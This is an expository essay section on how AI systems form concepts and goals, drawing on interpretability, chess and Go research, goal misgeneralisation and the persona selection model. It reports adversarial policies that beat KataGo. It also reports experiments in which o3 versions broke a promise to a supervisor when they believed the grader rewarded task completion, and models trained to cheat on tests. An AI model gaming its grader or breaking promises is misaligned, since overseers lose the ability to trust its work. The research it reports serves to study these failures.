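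Eklund thinks that languages with grue-like words are clearly possible, and that human languages may already contain some of these words. He reserves "alien" for deeper differences of structure, which are hard to identify. For example, "Socrates Plato" looks like a sentence from an alien language because it consists of two names, but it would mean only that Socrates is Plato if speakers had a convention of putting two names together to say that both refer to the same person. A machine's sentences could also look like ordinary English but have a different underlying structure, though Eklund calls this suggestion speculative.

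Eklund believes that languages with alien structures are possible, mainly because he finds the arguments against them weak. Davidson, for example, held that every sentence must describe something as being a certain way, but Eklund thinks the only basis for this claim is how familiar sentences work. His reasoning supports the possibility of such languages but doesn't show that any machine has one. The machine concepts that researchers have studied in chess and Go sort situations into kinds, so they are at most grue-like.

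### Xeno-representations

In *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues proposed searching language models for concepts that people lack. They define M as the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H as the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, such as refusal or sentiment. The remainder, X = M \ H, contains what they call xeno-representations.

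This definition groups distinctions people haven't learned yet with those they can't learn. If X contains whatever has no adequate counterpart among the concepts available to people, a distinction leaves X as soon as somebody learns it.

They use a counting argument to show that a network can have properties that no human description captures. Suppose a network can be in infinitely many internal states. Any set of these states is a possible property, which the network has whenever its state is in the set. A description is a finite string of symbols, and we could arrange all finite strings in one endless numbered list. The mathematician Georg Cantor showed that such a list must leave some properties out. We can pick a different state for each number on the list and define a new property that each of these states has exactly when it lacks the property described at its number. The new property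 differs from every property on the list in at least one case, so no finite string describes it.

A real network stores its values with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, N, and 2^N possible properties. Each property can be described, if only by listing the states that have it, but most of the descriptions are very long. For example, a network of ten units, each on or off, has 1,024 states and 2^1,024 possible properties. There are fewer than 2^1,000 descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one property in 16 million has a description that short.

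This gap concerns possible distinctions, nearly all of which nothing uses. Suppose a thermostat's reading can take any value between 0 and 40 degrees. There are more sets of temperatures in that range than there are descriptions, yet the thermostat uses only one distinction, whether the room is below 20 degrees. Pierucci and colleagues themselves call it an empirical question whether trained models use distinctions that people can't describe.

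In the infinite case, some properties lack a finite description, and a digital network can't use any of them. The network is a finite program with a finite list of parameters, so any distinction it uses is described by the code and parameters that draw it. This doesn't show that X is empty, because a description with a billion numbers in it wouldn't give anyone a concept. A property can be describable without being understandable, so the counting argument doesn't settle whether X is empty.

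### Why researchers mostly find human concepts

Pierucci and colleagues make a stronger point about how researchers search. Just as the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe, they ask why researchers who look inside networks keep finding familiar things such as truth, refusal and political perspective. They answer that researchers mostly search for those things. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a property from a network's activations. People must first label examples of the property, so a probe can find only what people have thought of. Some methods start without labels, but researchers still tend to judge the results by whether they can name them.

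This weakens the evidence that models contain only human concepts, but it isn't evidence that they contain others. Even an unbiased search would probably find many human concepts, since language models learn from human writing.

To find a concept that people lack, Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for an internal state that meets three conditions: researchers can find it reliably in many contexts, changing it has specific effects on what the model does, and every attempt to describe its meaning remains weak or unstable. Such a state would be a wordless concept, at least until someone found a better description. The paper gives only hypothetical examples, such as a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch in a computer program. "Violated expectation" is only an approximate name for this feature.

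They also suggest where such concepts might develop. In earlier experiments they review, programs trained to cooperate could invent effective codes that people found hard to interpret. Programs that began with human language drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for a task that did not involve language. Training on human writing may therefore not keep a machine's concepts human if later training rewards something else.

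### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues fully worked out an unexpected method that a network had learned. They trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 113, then 100 + 50 gives 37, as on a clock with 113 hours.

A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network instead turns each number into a rotation, in steps that *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also sets out:

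1. It represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, for several whole numbers k, and does the same for b.
2. It combines these with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) and adds up the results for the different values of k. It gives the answer with the highest total.

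The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, an answer off by one scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. With k = 30, the same wrong answer scores about −0.10. When the two scores are added, the right answer gets 2 and the wrong one gets about 0.90, so a few values of k are enough to make the right answer stand out.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the network's parameters and by deleting parts of the calculation. They also explained why the network, long after memorising its examples, seems to start getting new sums right all at once. The rotation method had been growing gradually inside the network before then, so someone who tracked the method, rather than only the scores, could have seen the change coming.

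People can learn this method, and it is a mild case in one respect, because mathematicians already had the concept of a rotation and only its use for simple addition was new. The task alone doesn't determine the method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention heads can learn a method that doesn't rely on trigonometric identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating network, which received the numbers as pictures, also used periodic features and trigonometric identities. The Platonic hypothesis leads us to expect this sort of agreement across different inputs.

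### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network of grandmaster strength. It detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts of their own, or hold the human ones in a form that is harder to detect.

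Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from the program's choices instead of from human labels. They selected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Then they looked for concepts that explained the program's plans:

1. **Extraction.** They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. At each step t, z⁺ stands for the network's activations in the preferred line and z⁻ for those in a worse one. They searched for a list of weights v, mostly zeros, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. The list v represents a concept that is more present in the preferred line. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)
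2. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the later version's move in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.
3. **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct v more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

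Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
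| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The sample is tiny, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, but think this is less likely for players who already do so routinely.

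In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Each of these ideas is familiar to strong players, but the combination was new.

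People appear able to learn these concepts, at least in part, but the concepts are very hard to put into words. The players learned them from examples, and Schut and colleagues say their own descriptions may not capture them fully. The study can't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, because its filters kept only those that another network could learn from examples.

The history of Go offers weaker evidence on a larger scale. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the unresolved areas of a board depend on one another. They added stones at random and recorded how this changed a Go program's forecast of who would control each area. This interdependence rose in professional games from 1980 to 2026, peaking in the years after the program AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016. It came close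 to the level in games between strong programs. Changes in simple habits, such as how far apart players place successive stones, did not seem to explain the rise. But the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. If professionals did learn this style from programs, they learned it before anyone could measure it.

### The blind spot in Go programs

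In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Good players must therefore judge which groups are "alive", meaning safe from capture. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any person, so it would seem to have mastered this concept.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacking program loses to human amateurs.

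KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and the original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of later versions of this repair and two other repairs. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and KataGo learned to defend against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which is less tied to local patterns. The table shows the results of ring attacks, with a newly trained attacker for each repair.

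| Program under attack | Positions it searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More of the same training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More again, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

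The repairs made attacks harder to find, but none removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent ring shapes, a concept that human amateurs easily learn. The program also seems to have had its own version of "alive", which matched ours on nearly every position in its training but differed on rings. The researchers suspect that self-play training is the cause, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

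In a forum discussion, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one participant took this as a point against natural abstraction. The participant added that how serious a point it is depends on whether KataGo nearly has the human concept, with one or two faults, or has a vast number of small errors. The failed repairs suggest more than one or two faults. But a commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the later attacks, suggested that some of those attacks may work by delaying the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect, in which case the fault is limited foresight rather than a missing concept.

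KataGo's version of "alive" is the closest of these cases to a wordless concept. Wang and colleagues partly located it by changing a single stone to break a ring and finding a few components of one layer that responded very differently. People can also use it. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, then won over 90% of games against a leading KataGo program on a public server without a computer's help. But nobody has stated exactly which groups KataGo will misjudge. The rings that defeated the repaired versions differed from earlier ones in ways that matter little to a human player. A complete statement may still be possible, because the obstacle could be the network's size rather than the limits of human thought.

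### Whether any concept is out of reach

No study has yet found a machine concept that people could never grasp. It is hard to say what would count as finding one, because researchers who can't interpret a machine's internal state may just need more time, better examples or new mathematics. Eklund describes a language that people could never speak, but no finite machine could store it either, because it has infinitely many sentences that have no parts, one for every set of ways the world could be.

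The size of a machine's rule is a more realistic obstacle. The rule might depend on thousands of measurements at once and have no summary short enough for a person to keep in mind. Learners that generalise well usually find rules that are simple in their own terms, but such a rule can be very long when translated into ours, as with the machines that measured parcels differently.

The AlphaZero study suggests looking for concepts that a weaker network quickly learns from examples but human experts still cannot apply after long teaching. Such concepts might be beyond people. Five of the study's 13 chess concepts brought no improvement, but each was tested with only about four puzzles before teaching and four after, so this is very weak evidence.

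The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that machines will mostly keep human concepts of everyday objects as they improve, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than the features people use. It expects much greater differences in physics, mathematics and specialised fields, where people keep replacing their concepts with more useful ones. The examples from arithmetic, chess and Go fit this prediction, though researchers choose such subjects partly because the right answers are easy to check. The essay doesn't discuss moral concepts such as harm and honesty, which matter more for predicting a machine's values.

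If a machine had a concept that people could not grasp, researchers could still detect when the corresponding internal state was active and test what the machine did when they changed it, as Pierucci and colleagues propose. This would help them predict its behaviour in situations like those they had tested. To predict its behaviour in a new kind of situation, they would need to know how the machine extends the concept. The repaired versions of KataGo went wrong in extending a concept to new situations.

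## How training turns perceived features into goals

A machine can value only what it can represent in some way, but it may represent thousands of things and value only a few. Training selects those few. In reinforcement learning, it does so through a short formula, which shows why the machine's values can differ from those the trainer intended.

### The policy gradient

A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Let π(a | x) be the probability of action a given the input x, and let R(a) be the reward that the action earns. The average reward for that input is

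J = Σ π(a | x) × R(a)

where the sum runs over all the actions. To raise J, the algorithm needs its gradient, ∇J, which gives the rate at which J changes with each parameter. The parameters affect the probabilities but not the rewards, and by a rule of calculus ∇π equals π × ∇ ln π. So

∇J = Σ π(a | x) × R(a) × ∇ ln π(a | x)

This is an average over the actions the learner takes, so the learner can estimate it simply by acting. After each action, the algorithm changes the parameters θ by

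Δθ = α × R × ∇ ln π(a | x)

where α sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. A large reward therefore means a large push in that direction.

The reward enters this formula only as a number, so the trainer's reasons for giving it make no difference to the update.

The simplest kind of policy multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. When a reward comes, training changes each weight in proportion to its feature's value at that moment, so a weight stays the same if its feature was zero. The weight on a feature with a large value increases a lot, even if the trainer didn't know the feature was there.

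### A cart with two sensors

Suppose a delivery cart learns to turn towards the loading bay at a fork. The bay has a lamp, which its owners want it to follow, and a humming refrigerator. The cart's light sensor reads +1 when the lamp is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. Its microphone gives +3 or −3 for the hum. The cart calculates

total = w₁ × light + w₂ × sound

and turns right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). Both weights start at zero, so its first turn is a coin toss.

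The reward is 1 for a correct turn and 0 for a wrong one. When the cart makes a correct turn to which it had given probability p, the formula adds α(1 − p) × 1 to the first weight and α(1 − p) × 3 to the second. On left turns the readings are negative, but so is the total required for a correct turn, so the signs cancel. The weights therefore grow in the ratio 1 to 3 throughout training. The larger weight also multiplies the larger reading, so the two readings contribute to the decision in the ratio 1 to 9.

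Suppose the refrigerator is now moved to the other side of the fork. With α = 0.1, a cart that had made only one correct turn would still follow the lamp 40% of the time. If training had instead continued until the total for a right turn was 5, with 0.5 from the light and 4.5 from the sound, the cart would have been turning correctly 99.3% of the time by the end of training. With the refrigerator moved, its total would be 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and it would follow the lamp less than 2% of the time. The additional training would have made the cart better at its task in the original setup, but also more likely to follow the sound instead of the lamp when the two were on opposite sides.

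If an engineer had rescaled the microphone's reading to +1 or −1, the two features would have ended up equally strong. Engineers routinely rescale raw inputs, but nobody sets the strength of the features that a deep network computes itself.

Something similar happens in larger networks and in ordinary classification. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports that gradient training can lead a model to depend on a shortcut, a feature that works only in the training data, even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks trained on data that one feature dominates. Shortcuts were among the features these networks learn most readily, and they kept a large influence after training. Experiments with more complex networks gave similar results.

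### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on this problem in goal-seeking agents are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that acts incompetently has failed in a different and usually less dangerous way.

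The main example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

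The other experiments followed the same plan.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A red diagonal line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, with reward only for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

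The agent's success rate can hide this failure, because the path to the end of a level often runs through the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the CoinRun agent had learned two wrong goals. Its training method used a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin did not noticeably affect it. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop beside the wall.

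A few informative examples largely fixed the problem. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the cheese maze, however, the agent relied on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

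Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that training may not remove a wrong goal if examples that distinguish it from the right one are rare. Suppose the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop with that agent. The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive, and whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias.

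Their remedy uses a second program to search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program keeps moving it away from the corner. If the search is perfect, an agent trained to keep its worst shortfall small can't have the wrong goal in any level the program can build. In practice, the method did better than ordinary training but sometimes failed. It also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and a simulator that can separate the two features, so the cart's owners would have to think of making the refrigerator movable.

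### Predicting goals from a training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) went further and tried to predict which goals an agent would learn. They trained 298 agents to find objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes. Some had a single goal, and others learned a second goal after the first. The researchers then offered the agents 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair each agent reached first.

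The agents chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training had required them to. The researchers used the agents' choices in some pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the other pairs tested, the agent preferred the object with the higher score.

Their model of how these preferences form generalizes the cart example. Each feature has a salience, which determines how quickly training attaches value to it. If a goal has two features with saliences of 1 and 3, the first ends up with a tenth of the goal's value and the second with nine tenths, the same 1 to 9 ratio as the lamp and the hum.

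The model also covers training in stages. Suppose colour and shape are equally salient, and an agent first learns to find a red cross worth 1. Red and cross each get a value of 0.5. The agent then learns to find a red ring, also worth 1. Red already contributes 0.5, so training splits the remaining 0.5 equally between red and ring. The final values are 0.75 for red, 0.5 for cross and 0.25 for ring. Between a cross and a ring of the same colour, the agent should prefer the cross, even though its latest training rewarded only rings.

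The real agents behaved in broadly this way. They kept earlier values, and a feature shared by both goals limited the value of the new feature. The model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried. It used 57 settings shared across all the agents, each of which had 4.8 million parameters. A version fitted only to one-stage training also predicted the results of two-stage training. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, which suggests that order mattered less than the example implies.

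In these mazes, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, but Langosco's maze agent mostly chose colour over shape. Both groups used convolutional networks, so knowing the type of network is not enough to predict which feature will influence an agent more. That prediction requires measuring salience for the particular network and objects, so Brown and Young's success depended on having similar agents to measure, which the developer of a new kind of system may lack.

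### When the learner already has tendencies

Unlike the cart, whose weights started at zero, a language model begins reinforcement learning with many tendencies from pre-training, and the reward changes how often each appears. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a simple case of this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The two sets of questions were identical apart from their labels.

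They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The answers were the same for both labels, so the model hadn't forgotten them. The reward had reinforced Alice's character as a whole, including her other habits.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed an idealised mixture of fixed tendencies, in which training gradually eliminates any tendency that earns less reward than the best one. If two tendencies tie for the best reward, the one more common at the start pulls further ahead, because it produces more of the rewarded answers and so is reinforced more. When two motives earn the same reward, the model's earlier training may therefore determine which one grows. The researchers don't expect natural failures to look much like Alice and Bob,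 whose habits they had designed.

### Whether agents aim at reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is part of the process that shapes a reinforcement learner, and that people who describe the learner as wanting reward confuse this process with the learner's own aim. He gives the example of a robot whose trainer rewards it by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. During training, the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the reward strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes the updates to its network. It has never been rewarded for acting on thoughts about the button, so it has no particular reason to press it. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button might change it into a robot that no longer collects rubbish.

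Turner argued that training selects equally for getting reward and for everything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the maze, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward. Turner was responding to the common argument that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects agents for getting it.

Turner has narrowed the argument in several ways. He first wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, but later corrected this because it is not true of policy gradients in general. An update to a deep network makes the rewarded action more likely by changing whichever parameters can do so, and this may weaken some of the computations that were active. He also limited the essay to methods like the policy gradient, which don't plan by predicting rewards. The forum question *when is reward ever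 the optimization target* records an objection by the essayist Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also no longer applies one of his arguments to language models. He had assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after it had formed other aims, but a language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far such models follow their graders, the automatic processes that score their work. This is difficult because a model that wants to do as its developers intend and one that wants to please the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two motives by changing what the models believed:

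1. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles.
2. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning had made the model's behaviour depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

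In tests on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or leadership. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other authorities, the model's choice between them changed comparatively little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

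These experiments don't directly refute Turner. He counts an agent as aiming at reward if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward, and nobody offered the o3 versions that choice. They may have cared about the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else. But the results undermine the expectation that an agent will come to care about its task and give little weight to how it is scored. Like the hum, the grader's checks are a strong signal that nobody asked the learner to follow. For a model that already has a concept of a grader, predicting what the grader will check is useful on almost every training task, whereas caring about bins helps only with rubbish.

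*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, lists three kinds of motive that could all earn the highest reward. An AI may want reward or something close to it. It may have a distant goal of its own and seek reward so that developers keep it in use. Or it may have a mix of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. If the scoring has flaws, the developers' intended motive earns less than these, but the AI may still end up with it if earlier training made it likely enough. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model omits an important influence on an AI's motives, the AI's own reflection, which may change them.

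### Pointing a goal at something in the world

People mostly care about things in the world, such as whether a room is really tidy, but a reward comes from a measurement. A capable cleaning robot might represent whether the room is tidy, whether it looks tidy on camera, and whether its supervisor thinks it is tidy. All three match throughout training, so even if the robot has exactly our concept of a tidy room, training updates cannot tie its goal to that concept rather than to the other two.

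Researchers call this the pointers problem. The forum essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes it as a central difficulty of alignment, because human values concern very abstract things while simple functions of the sensors are easier to train on. It proposes finding the right concept inside the machine's model of the world and basing the training signal on that. This requires the model to keep each concept in one place, and the essay acknowledges that the evidence on whether language models do so is mixed. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it used the new location when asked about the tower, but it didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome.

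A good model of the world doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour either. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent in Crafter, a simple survival game with 22 achievements. The agent earned 1 point the first time it unlocked each achievement, plus 0.1 for each unit of health it gained and minus 0.1 for each unit it lost. It learned the rules well. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and in 95.61% of test cases the agent's estimate of future reward was highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present.

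In Crafter, 69% of the agent's games ended with it walking into lava. Once it had most of the achievements, it had little left to gain and could still lose points through hunger or injury, while dying in lava carried no penalty. A penalty of 2 points for dying stopped the behaviour. The fault here was in the score, whereas in CoinRun the agent learned something else even though the score was right. A forecaster has to check for both problems, because reading the scoring rule carefully would have revealed only the one in Crafter.

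### Evolution and sweeteners

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training doesn't produce the drives that one trains for. Their main analogy is with natural selection, which in effect trained our ancestors for a single result, passing on their genes. It gave them drives that had led to this result in the past, such as a taste for sweet food, which in nature is usually ripe fruit or honey and so provides energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides essentially no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to similarly leave an AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to lead to reward. Once the AI is powerful enough to create new options, they expect it to satisfy those drives in ways that have nothing to do with what its makers wanted.

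Langosco and colleagues make a milder version of the comparison and add that a substitute goal can be easier to learn because it gives more frequent feedback. An animal finds out several times a day whether it has eaten well but may never find out how many descendants it has.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his reply, argues that evolution could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because nobody had that concept until recently, whereas language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before the training meant to shape their motives. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks that learning the concept first makes it more likely to become part of the model's motives. He also notes that simple training methods have produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to new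 situations, and argues that pessimists who count bad surprises as evidence should count these results too.

The evolutionary analogy shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that pursue another, and CoinRun is an example of this in a machine. The analogy is less useful for predicting how large the gap will be. Evolution changes genes, which only indirectly shape what a brain learns, while gradient descent changes the network itself. Developers can also test a model in new situations and correct it before release, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do with their mazes. Our ancestors never encountered sucralose, so natural selection could not correct their response to it.

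Knowing what an animal detects can help us predict such drives, including our taste for artificial sweeteners. Uexküll could predict that his tick would drink any fluid of the right temperature because he knew what it detected. Similarly, someone who knew that the tongue responds to the shape of certain molecules, and does not measure energy, could have predicted that people would enjoy any harmless substance with molecules of the right shape. They could not have predicted which substance chemists would find, or when.

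Carlsmith's reply is consistent with the policy gradient. A reward doesn't strengthen a feature whose value is zero, so evolution had no concept of fitness to strengthen, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen a language model's concept of honesty. But the model also learned about sounding honest and satisfying an examiner from the same text that it learned about honesty from. All of these concepts are present when reinforcement learning begins, and acting on any of them often earns the same reward.

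The o3 experiment shows that a model can have the right concept and still not act on it. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty, so it understood what keeping the promise involved. But it usually broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted something else. On this evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training can strengthen a motive nobody asked for.

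The motive itself is familiar, however, since some pupils also work only for the mark. Carlsmith observes that AI misbehaviour so far has mostly served goals that people can recognise, such as completing the task. But he finds it plausible that the motives of current systems would look quite strange if we really understood them.

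## What changes when a machine learns from human writing

In *You Are What You Eat* (2015), the philosopher Andy Clark suspected that the more machines learned from enormous data sets, the more they would think in recognisably human ways. By then, many other writers on machine learning expected it to produce alien minds, because the machines would find patterns in the data that their own engineers couldn't follow.

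His reason was the data they would need. A machine with broad general knowledge has to learn from a broad source of facts, and the largest one available is the trail that people leave online in their posts, pictures, searches and purchases. Clark called this the "big data food chain". To predict those records, a machine has to find whatever best explains them, and much of what explains them is human interests and human categories. Clark accepted that engineers might be unable to read off what the machine had learned, but he denied that this would make it alien. (We can't read one another's neurons either.)

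He called the prediction tentative. He noted that a machine that saw the records of whole populations might model people less as individuals than as one large system. Emotion and motivation might also depend on having a body, with its gut feelings and responses to danger, although people have written a great deal about those too. If machines did turn on us, he expected them to do so in familiar ways, and he thought we could probably prevent this by giving them respect and freedom.

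Clark's prediction about concepts has held up fairly well, except for concepts tied to the senses and movement, on which the language models that Xu and colleagues tested did worse. His argument is weaker on motives, because swindlers and social workers have both written a lot online, and a machine that learned from all of it could understand both and act like either.

### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model in February 2026 as an attempt to predict which it will act like. It builds on a network's ability to model the people in a text. For example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a job reference, unaware that he wants the job himself. In the completion, he gives her a lukewarm reference.

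A persona is a character of this kind, with traits and aims, that a network can simulate. The model has four parts:

1. Pre-training teaches the network many personas, and with them a set of guesses about what the assistant in a dialogue would be like. Some guesses are more probable than others.
2. Each post-training example counts as evidence. It makes the characters who would have given that reply more probable and the others less so.
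3. Training leaves a narrower range of characters, not a single one, and the conversation in progress narrows it further.
4. The resulting character, "the Assistant", largely determines how the system behaves. To predict the system, we should therefore ask what the Assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous essayist janus, who both wrote in 2022 about language models as simulating the agents behind a text. They also credit later work by Evan Hubinger, Murray Shanahan, Steven Byrnes and the pseudonymous nostalgebraist.

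The Assistant is distinct from the network. We can sensibly discuss Hamlet's aims, although he never existed, without attributing them to the paper he is printed on. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the network has a human psychology, or even that it always stays in character. When users ask some assistants to repeat one word many times, the output eventually degenerates into something like pre-training text. Marks and colleagues also accept that post-training teaches new skills. No persona in the pre-training data knew Anthropic's format for operating software tools, so on their account the network learns that the Assistant knows it.

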